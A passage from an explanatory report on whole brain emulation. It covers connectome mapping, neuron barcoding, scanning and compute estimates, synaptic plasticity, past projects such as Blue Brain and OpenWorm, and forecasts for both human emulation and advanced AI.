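Such software may be close. Every correction a person makes is also a training example, and *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses past corrections to automate later ones. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) contains 716,485 expert decisions on data from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains. A model trained on these decisions judges proposed corrections as accurately as people do.

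Software that matches people on single proofreading decisions can still get a neuron wrong, because each neuron needs so many decisions. One mouse dataset took more than a million edits for about 1,500 cells, or roughly 700 per cell. If software got 99% of those right, each neuron would still have about seven mistakes on average. But we expect proofreading to be the first of the big obstacles to be overcome, because AI has improved so quickly at tasks with checkable answers.

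### Barcodes for neurons

E11 Bio's remedy is to make neurons easier to tell apart. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (2025), Park, Sheridan and colleagues injected a mouse's brain with a mixture of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. Each infected neuron received a random selection of these genes, and the proteins they encode filled the cell. Each marker is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. The team later expanded the tissue fivefold and stained for the markers in turn.

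If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged. With barcodes, software could trace the labelled neurons eight times as far before making a mistake as it could with a single colour, and could reconnect fibres across gaps of hundreds of microns. The test covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and neurons the viruses missed got no barcode.

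Scaling this up to a person would need more barcodes and much better delivery. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would help tell them apart. Delivery is the worse problem, because a good virus injected into the bloodstream currently reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

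The barcodes also have to be added while the person is alive, because only living neurons can make the proteins. That person would have to accept gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan. Brains already in storage can't be barcoded, so copying them would depend on better software.

### How long the scan would take

LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. A microscope that kept up this pace day and night would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so

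1,200,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 920,000 microscope-years.

Much faster optics exist. LICONN records about 17 million voxels a second, while a system called ExA-SPIM records 946 million, which is 56 times as many. If ExA-SPIM's speed could be combined with LICONN's sharpness, the scan would need

920,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,500 microscope-years.

An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,500 of them would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. That is a large sum for neuroscience, but a small part of what one large technology company spends on data centres in a year.

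But nobody has combined the two. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but those brains were expanded only threefold in each direction. Even with fourfold expansion, its resolution is 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is fine enough to follow a few labelled neurons but far too coarse to map all of them. A planned lens should improve the sideways resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, compared with about 20 for LICONN.

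The estimate also assumes that the microscopes never stop, which is optimistic. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put their average at 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. A similar loss would cancel most of the gain from faster optics. Each extra round of staining would also add to the total, because the microscopes would have to image the tissue again.

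Electron microscopes would need about 190,000 to 380,000 machine-years to scan a human brain at those average speeds and a voxel size of 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate that 30,000 machines could do it in a decade, which is 300,000 machine-years and falls within that range. Each machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million.

All of these figures are extrapolations from tiny samples. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The largest piece that researchers have densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects are aiming for ten cubic millimetres.

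At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes). By one estimate, that is around 15% of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing. That would leave about 19 exabytes, which the biggest data-centre operators could store.

### From a wiring map to a working neuron

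The map also needs a functional model, which describes how each neuron responds to its inputs. The simplest equation in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the type behind Eon's fly:

τ × dV/dt = (E − V) + R × I.

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and dV/dt is how fast it changes. E is its resting value, I is the current arriving from synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards E. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

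Wrong synaptic strengths can spoil an emulation even if its wiring is perfect. A neuron with typical values rests at −65 millivolts, fires at −50, and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the input pushes the voltage up by 10 millivolts (R × I = 10), it settles at −55 and the neuron never fires. If the input is twice as strong, the voltage heads for −45 and crosses the threshold after 28 milliseconds. The neuron then resets and starts again, firing about 36 times a second.

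More detailed models include parts of the cell that this equation leaves out. The numbers below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, are the amounts of computation needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond.

| Model | What it tracks | Arithmetic operations | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4–40 | Bursts of spikes, ion channels, the cell's shape |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable | 10–40, or up to thousands for high accuracy | The ion channels that cause the spiking patterns |
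| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and the channels that let sodium and potassium through | Hundreds to over 1,000 | The cell's shape |
| Multi-compartment | The same, separately for several parts of the cell | Hundreds or more for each part | Most of the cell's chemistry |

The cell's shape matters because a dendrite can do some processing itself. Several signals that arrive together on one branch may set off a local spike, while the same signals spread over the whole cell do not. A model that divides the cell into two to five compartments may capture most of this, but researchers have tried models with thousands. A much more detailed program can simulate every atom in an ion channel, but it usually covers less than a few millionths of a second, so nobody expects to run a brain that way.

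Choosing the equations for a brain model is easier than finding the right values for their parameters. Different combinations of values can produce the same activity, so a model that matches a recording may still have the wrong values and fail in a new situation. The best way to tell these combinations apart is to stimulate one neuron and record how others respond. Researchers can do this across small nervous systems. In a human brain, they would have to open the skull and genetically alter the neurons, and they still couldn't reach most of them.

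The settings for an upload will therefore have to come mostly from the dead brain's structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn how structure relates to function in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can both record neural activity and map the wiring, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but a rule that works for a fly's neurons may not work for a person's, and researchers can't record activity from a dead brain to check whether it does.

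### Why a frozen emulation can't learn

The equations above describe fast signalling, which takes milliseconds, but a brain also changes over longer periods. A synapse may weaken for a second or so after heavy use, and other changes in strength last for hours or years. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The longer-lasting changes are how a brain learns, and they are much harder to model.

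A common rule for them depends on the timing of spikes:

change in strength = A × e^(−t/T) if the sending neuron fires first,
change in strength = −B × e^(−t/T) if the receiving neuron fires first.

Here t is the time between the two spikes, T is a few tens of milliseconds, and A and B set the size of the changes. The synapse gets stronger when its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and so may have helped cause the spike. But this simple rule incorrectly predicts how the synapse changes when neurons fire quickly or in bursts, so researchers have developed more complicated versions.

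Many brain models leave out lasting changes and keep every synaptic strength fixed. Such a model can respond to a question, and the resulting activity may continue for a while, but once it dies down, the network is exactly as it was before. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs for two human-scale scenarios. Both have this limitation, and the researchers acknowledge that neither could form new memories.

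The closest human comparison to an upload with frozen synapses is Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could talk, joke and recall his childhood, but he forgot people he had just met. He could improve at some physical skills with practice, though, so his synapses were still changing. The upload would be worse off because it couldn't learn even those skills. It could record new events in a diary, but it would have to reread the diary whenever it needed to remember them.

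The rules for how synapses change are hard to work out because researchers need to see the same synapse before and after it changes. Electron and expansion microscopy can't do this because they image dead tissue. Microscopes for living brains can show some synapses near the surface growing and shrinking, but they can't track most of the molecules involved. Electrodes can record a single cell precisely, but usually only for minutes or hours. Researchers can train many animals and preserve each at a different time, but then they have to separate the effects of learning from the ordinary differences between animals. They can also study neurons in a dish, but the conditions there are unnatural.

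Errors in these rules could be hard to notice. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people from forming new memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation. Similarly, an upload with faulty plasticity might greet its family convincingly on the first day but become a different person over the following months, and a short test of old memories would miss the problem.

One reason for optimism is that the rules probably depend mostly on the type of cell and its molecules, while much of what makes a person individual lies in the wiring. If so, neuroscientists could work out the rules once and reuse them for every upload, adjusting for genetic differences.

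### How much chemistry matters

Nobody knows which of the brain's other parts an emulation needs. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, affect how synapses work, but most models leave them out. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole circuits respond. Neuropeptides, small signalling proteins, can linger much longer than ordinary transmitters. Studies have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. Researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

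These chemicals clearly affect behaviour. Even though a worm has only 302 neurons, worms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally in many ways. But instead of tracking every molecule, a model could perhaps represent most of the chemistry with a few numbers per brain region, much as a weather forecast can use air pressure without following each molecule of air.

If the scan needs to record only twenty proteins, existing stains may be nearly sufficient for small samples, but Schons warns that researchers might find they need hundreds. Software can reduce the work by learning to predict where a protein is from the shape of the tissue, as the LICONN team did for some synaptic proteins. However, it can predict only proteins whose presence affects that shape. If a team discovers after scanning someone that it needed to record another protein, it may have no tissue left to stain.

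For this reason it would be reckless to scan a person before working out the functional model, unless the person was dying anyway. A careful project would emulate trained mice, check that the emulations had kept what the mice had learned, and only then move on to people.

### The computer

Schons considers the shortage of data a bigger obstacle than the hardware, and the lack of a faithful worm emulation supports this view. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has.

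Simulating a human brain would take a lot of hardware. Even with the simplest model neurons, Schons estimates that it would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and 20,000 graphics chips. Such estimates depend heavily on how the program works.

Simulating the neurons themselves takes fairly little computation. If each of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons needs up to 40 operations per millisecond, the total is at most about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each need something like 3,500 operations per millisecond, which brings the total to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

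Synapses take more computation because there are so many. This estimate assumes 170 trillion, slightly above one count of 164 trillion for the outer layer of the brain alone. If the program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, with eight operations per update, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, close to Schons's figure. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second on the large, regular multiplications that AI systems use, but only about 7 × 10¹³ on the irregular arithmetic of a brain model. The emulation needs 14,000 chips at the faster speed or 200,000 at the slower one.

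Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, all of them together take up 2.7 petabytes. Reading all of that 10,000 times a second would need the combined memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s.

Most of this work is unnecessary, because a typical synapse receives only about one spike a second. An event-driven program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the previous spike. That reduces the arithmetic for synapses several hundredfold, and a few thousand chips could then do all the calculations.

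The chips still have to store every synapse, so memory now sets the number needed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

| What the emulation stores | Memory | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified synapses | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |
| Detailed synapses with fixed long-term strengths | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Detailed synapses that can learn | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |

The last row assumes that learning doubles the data per synapse. Using lower-precision numbers would reduce the totals, as would leaving out the weakest synapses, if that turns out to be harmless. With these savings, a learning emulation might fit on 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would cut the count by more than two-thirds. But if the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues report, every figure in the table would rise about sixfold.

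Machines of this size exist. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and the AI company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024. But at 700 watts per chip, 34,000 H100s draw 24 megawatts, more than a million times as much power as the brain they would emulate.

All of this assumes that simulating electrical signals and a little chemistry is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap put the computing required at 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. At the top of that range, the emulation would need ten billion times the peak speed of xAI's cluster.

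### How fast an emulation could think

For a mind running on the kind of computer described here, thinking a few times faster is more realistic than the thousandfold speedup Moravec gives his patient, who wakes up in the machine.

The program advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and the chips must finish each step before starting the next. At real speed, they have 100 microseconds to do so. If 20,000 H100s share the brain, each handles 4.3 million detailed neurons, and updating those takes about 12 microseconds, even with low-precision numbers. At five times real speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about eight for processing synapses and passing spikes between chips. At ten times real speed, they have only ten microseconds per step, which isn't enough to update the neurons.

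Adding chips gives each one fewer neurons to update, but more spikes have to travel between chips. At a hundred times the brain's speed, a simulation step lasts one microsecond, and a message between two chips in a large cluster can easily take longer than that. Programmers can ease the problem by sending spikes in batches, since a real spike takes about a millisecond to affect the next neuron. They could also use simpler neuron models, which need far less arithmetic.

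Existing simulations are much slower than this. The Fudan simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain, and a Japanese model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower. Both used older hardware than the H100, and better programs should make up much of the difference.

Chips designed for spiking networks might eventually go further, because they keep memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest systems built from such chips, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Holding a human brain's synapses would take about 1,300 of these systems, and they would still have to exchange spikes with one another.

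## Whether uploading research has stalled

People who say that uploading research has stalled could mean that it has made no progress, that it has broken its promises, that AI has advanced faster, or that nobody is closer to copying an individual. The research has made progress, since researchers can now map and record far more brain tissue than they could in 2008, at a much lower cost. The best-known promise, a simulated human brain by 2019, failed completely. AI has clearly advanced faster. Researchers have only just begun to collect the data they would need to copy an individual, and the most complete set comes from a fish larva.

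### A human brain within ten years

In a 2009 lecture, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, promised that a computer would simulate a human brain within ten years. He was already running Blue Brain, a project that began in 2005 on an IBM machine, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, excerpted from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, explained the plan's flaws well before the deadline.

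Seung credits Markram for his models of neurons. Markram's laboratory measured the electrical behaviour of many types of cortical cell, then modelled each type with hundreds of compartments. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so the team had to guess the wiring. They assumed that wherever an axon happens to touch a dendrite, a synapse forms with a certain probability. Other researchers had already found exceptions to this rule.

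Blue Brain also had no clear test of success. People could judge a finished human simulation by talking to it, but that wouldn't show whether a half-built one was being built correctly. The lack of a test also made rival claims hard to judge. When IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced a simulated cat brain later in 2009, Markram called it a "scam" in a letter copied to reporters, because Modha's neurons were much cruder than his own. Seung points out that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and that Markram's own work was open to the same doubt.

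In 2015, Blue Brain published its main result, a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex with some 31,000 neurons. The Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it in 2014, partly because they thought simulating the whole brain was premature, and the project then changed its leadership and aims. It produced brain atlases, brain-inspired computers and a shared research platform, but no working simulation of a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

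Markram's promise was wrong by a wide margin, and Kurzweil's forecast that people would be able to scan a brain and re-create its design by 2030 looks likely to fail too. But Markram's deadline is a poor measure of the field, because many neuroscientists rejected it at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom were far more cautious in their roadmap a year earlier.

### The worm that nobody has emulated

The worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is a more awkward case. Biologists published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, tracing the neurons by hand because their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm, so it seems strange to talk about copying the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

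The main reason is that the wiring map left out most of what a model needs, including which synapses excite and which inhibit. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the usual equations don't fit them. Seung writes that they are harder to measure than the neurons of a mouse or even a person. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once. In one of the largest sets that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers filmed about 60 worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two frames a second. The worm also keeps bending. Schons notes that its head can swing by nearly twice its own width every second, and software loses track of which cell is which.

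Even a perfect wiring map would have misled the modellers. In 2023, researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because some chemicals travel between neurons without using synapses.

OpenWorm, an open-source project that started in 2011, simulated a worm's nervous system and connected it to a simulated body. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed many values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nerves to the body, so the worm can't sense the effects of its own movements.

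BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 neurons in great detail, drives 96 muscles, and zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, estimated the rest from cells with similar functions, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of a real worm. Removing the synapses disrupted the model's forward movement, so the wiring contributes something. But this is fairly weak evidence that the wiring is right, because removing parts from any finely adjusted system tends to break it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum analysis, adds that BAAIWorm can't learn and doesn't copy any particular worm.

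Another team trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. Judging by how quickly they improved with more data, the team would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict roughly two minutes.

The worm may be a harder test than its size suggests. Its 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron may need its own model, shared only with its counterpart on the other side of the body. Seung argues that a human brain has far more neurons than types, so one good model of a type could serve for huge numbers of cells. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because modellers will still need the right equations for every human cell type, and they haven't yet shown that they can find them for a worm.

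Nobody has seriously funded the attempt, either. In 2023 a group of scientists proposed to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no organisation dedicated to emulating the worm, although they think a well-funded one could settle many of the open questions. The work so far shows that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate the worm, but it doesn't show whether a determined effort would fail.

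### Cheaper maps and larger recordings

In 1979 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, wrote that "it is no use asking for the impossible", and gave fully mapping and recording a cubic millimetre of brain as his example. Zimmer (2025) reports that more than 100 scientists have now done this in a mouse, though they haven't finished proofreading the wiring.

Mapping has also become much cheaper. Each neuron in the 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of fruit flies as well as worms.

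Mapping large brains would require a much bigger drop in cost. Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, whose neurons are larger and more branched. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Costs have halved about every five years since 1986. At that rate, getting from $1,000 to one cent would take almost ninety years. Automatic proofreading could make the next drop much faster. So could barcodes, if E11 Bio is right that it can develop enough of them to give every cell in a mouse brain its own.

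Recording has also improved since the 1980s, though estimates of the gain differ. Electrodes could then follow about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now follow a million cells in a mouse's cortex about 20 times a second. Schons describes this as a thousandfold gain over forty years, but his examples imply a 20,000-fold gain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, gives a growth rate of about fivefold per decade, or roughly 600-fold over forty years.

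Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many as today's best recordings make. A human brain would take about 860,000 times as many as today's best. If recording capacity keeps growing fivefold per decade, researchers would reach the mouse figure in about forty years and the human figure in about eighty-five, but the trend may well stop sooner because light can't reach deep into a large brain. Most plans for human emulation therefore depend on inferring from dead tissue how neurons behave.

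### One fish, recorded and scanned

To learn how behaviour follows from structure, researchers need to record brain activity and map brain structure in the same animal. A team from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google has collected both kinds of data from a zebrafish larva, which has about 100,000 neurons and a brain transparent enough to see through with a microscope. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded some 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other images. They then preserved the fish and scanned its brain with an electron microscope.

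The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The team released the recordings in March 2025 and expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. The recordings are limited because the microscope took only about one frame a second, far too slow to show single spikes, and the fish's head was held in place.

There is already some evidence that a fish's wiring can predict how its neurons behave. A different group mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one larva and built a very simple model of how they control its eyes. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in 20 other fish. This is encouraging because the prediction came largely from wiring. But the circuit does a simple job and seems to work much the same way in every fish, so we can learn little from it about memories, which differ between individuals.

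### The mouse programmes in late 2026

The largest public effort to map a mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says the programme also plans a map of the whole human brain, but at a lower resolution, which wouldn't be enough for an upload. The programme is still recruiting teams, and the funding call in NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* had a deadline in July 2026 and has another in February 2027.

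The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* says that one of the teams will map ten cubic millimetres with electron microscopes. That is ten times the largest piece mapped so far, but only about 2% of a mouse brain. E11 Bio (2025) warns that losing or damaging a few thin slices can split a map into disconnected pieces. It also says that nobody has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, and that a whole mouse brain would require doing so about 500 times.

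Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is much more ambitious. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* says the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and is adding one cubic millimetre a month. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning all of it would take more than forty years at that pace. Eon would also have to trace the neurons and find out how they behave.

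Eon says its scanning is speeding up, but there are good reasons to doubt the deadline. Eon raised $3.5 million in seed funding, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, whereas Schons, who is optimistic by most standards, thinks a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion. Eon also says in its publicity that its fly involves no machine learning, but its technical account describes body controllers that it trained to imitate real flies.

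The mouse programmes are active and growing, but none of them has produced a mouse connectome, let alone an emulation.

### People, money and the comparison with AI

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if they include related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a rough guess of tens of millions of dollars a year, at the low end, for emulation funding. AI gets hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times as much.

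Broader funding estimates depend on what they include. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That figure must use a narrow definition, because the NIH alone spends several times as much on neuroscience, though most of that money funds research with little connection to emulation.

New money is still arriving. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers his plan to bring the same imaging to the rest of biology. A month later, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. According to the article, the project's usefulness and feasibility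 are still in question. Such a model could be useful in medicine without being an emulation.

AI has advanced faster than uploading research. The best score on TasteVal, the test of research skill, rose about 85-fold in just over three years, while neural recording has grown about fivefold per decade. These figures measure different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

Money is part of the reason, and the difficulty of collecting data is another. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, whereas neuroscientists have to collect nearly all their data from living animals or slices of tissue. To record brain activity in another fish, a laboratory has to raise it and keep it still under a microscope, and the recording can still fail.

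Almost every other science is also advancing more slowly than AI, so a slower pace doesn't mean that uploading research has stalled. The difference in pace matters for uploading because uploading was supposed to help people keep up with machines.

### Progress on copying an individual

The claim that uploading research has stalled is most convincing for emulations of individuals. No emulation has reproduced anything that a particular animal learned. The 1986 worm map combined images from five animals, and BAAIWorm and Eon's fly also mix data from different individuals.

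Researchers at least have better material to work with. They have mapped synaptic connections in about ten worms and found that up to half can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour. Even a worm emulation would have to copy a particular individual if the effect is large, but much of the detail in a connectome may be unnecessary if it is small.

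The zebrafish data could help settle this. Once the wiring map is finished, researchers can build a model from it and check whether the model predicts the mapped fish's activity better than it predicts another fish's. An early machine-learning model, built without the wiring data, predicted the fish's activity no better when it was first trained on two other fish. That might mean that each brain needs its own data, but Zanichelli and colleagues caution against concluding much from one failed attempt.

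The zebrafish project didn't test whether a memory could survive the process. Zebrafish larvae can learn to avoid places where they have had electric shocks, so they would suit the same test as the trained and untrained flies. Until someone runs that test, progress on copying individuals consists of better data and doesn't include a working example.

### Forecasts for a human emulation

The most often quoted forecast for human emulation is 2064. People sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from a later paper by one of the roadmap's authors. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 imaginary futures on a computer, each with different guesses about how technology would develop. In each of them,

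arrival date = the latest of the dates when computing, scanning and neuroscience are ready.

For computing, the model picks a level of biological detail and a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, then extends past trends in the price of computers until the budget buys enough computing power. For scanning, it assumes that serious work begins at a random time within 30 years and takes about ten years. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a much wider range of finishing dates, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate it.

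Among the futures that reached emulation, the median date was 2064, and the middle half reached it between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% reached it before 2040. The median excludes the 20% of all futures in which computers never became powerful enough. Counting those as failures would move the halfway point to about 2070. An earlier version of the paper, which used different data on computer prices, gave a median of 2059, but 51% of its futures failed.

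In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the earlier version assumed the price of computing would soon stop falling for good. The objection is fair, since this assumption accounts for many of the failures. The model also can't show whether emulation is possible, because it assumes that neuroscientists will eventually succeed. Sandberg describes the model as mostly a combination of his own guesses and advises taking the results with "a great deal of salt".

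Developments since 2014 give reasons to move the forecast both earlier and later. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the forecast's futures, but if an emulation only has to model electrical signals and a little chemistry, existing clusters could already hold one, which would bring the date forward. The forecast placed the start of large-scale scanning within a 30-year window. Twelve of those years have passed without anyone starting such a scan of a human brain, which rules out the earliest dates.

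Neuroscience arrived last in 35% of the futures. Sandberg points out that emulation could then come suddenly, after a long period in which most people thought the field was getting nowhere. So a lack of visible results doesn't prove that the field has stalled, although a stalled field would look much the same from outside.

Schons gives a more recent forecast, based on expert interviews and trends in technology. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, in three to eight years if somebody invests about $100 million. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows for costs ten times as high and for a delay of 20 to 50 years in the human case, which extends his range to the late 2090s.

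The late 2040s is an optimistic date because it requires each stage to succeed and somebody to pay for the next one. Scanning would also have to become much cheaper. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than his whole budget for the emulation. He expects AI to speed up some of the work, but not the handling of tissue.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, also gives three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. It reports on the study that Schons led and interviews one of his co-authors, so it isn't an independent estimate.

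The two forecasts are also for different things. Sandberg models a project that scans one person's brain and turns the scan into a running program, which is close to an upload. Schons expects the first human emulation, which his optimistic forecast puts in the 2040s, to be generic rather than a copy of a particular person, because researchers will have to combine data from many people. He calls the transfer of a whole identity "another step up the speculation ladder" and gives no date for it.

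## Whether AI will come before uploading, and whether uploads could compete

Advanced AI will very probably arrive before anyone can upload a person. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, about when the most cautious forecasters expect advanced AI, and his emulation would be of a generic human brain rather than a particular person's. AI could then do much of the missing neuroscience, so uploading could still follow. But uploads would struggle to compete for work. By current estimates, an emulated worker would cost about 200 times as much as a living one, and AI would be cheaper than either.

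### Forecasts for advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) unusually precisely. The survey counts AGI as having arrived once most of the panel agree that a system on the market outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. They must also agree that the system costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

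The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both dates exclude the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it would move the experts' median date to the late 2050s.

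These dates look late, partly because they depend on "every" occupation, so one that is hard to automate can delay the whole forecast. The panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

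Other methods give earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on the growth of computing power centre on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies said in early 2026 that AGI was one to four years away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to cross a major threshold within a year or two. Company leaders have an interest in exciting investors, but they also see models that nobody outside their companies has used.

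The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

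The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a method simple enough to check by hand. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)].

Kokotajlo guesses that the speed-up is 2 now and will be 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. That gives a date 21 months away, in spring 2028. The estimate of the current speed-up is weak because some of the evidence comes from AI company staff rating their own productivity. If the current speed-up is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. All the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

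Advanced AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so an automated coder doesn't yet qualify. Still, given AI progress in 2026, the 2030s or slightly earlier seems a better guess than 2050 for when advanced AI will arrive.

### The order of arrival

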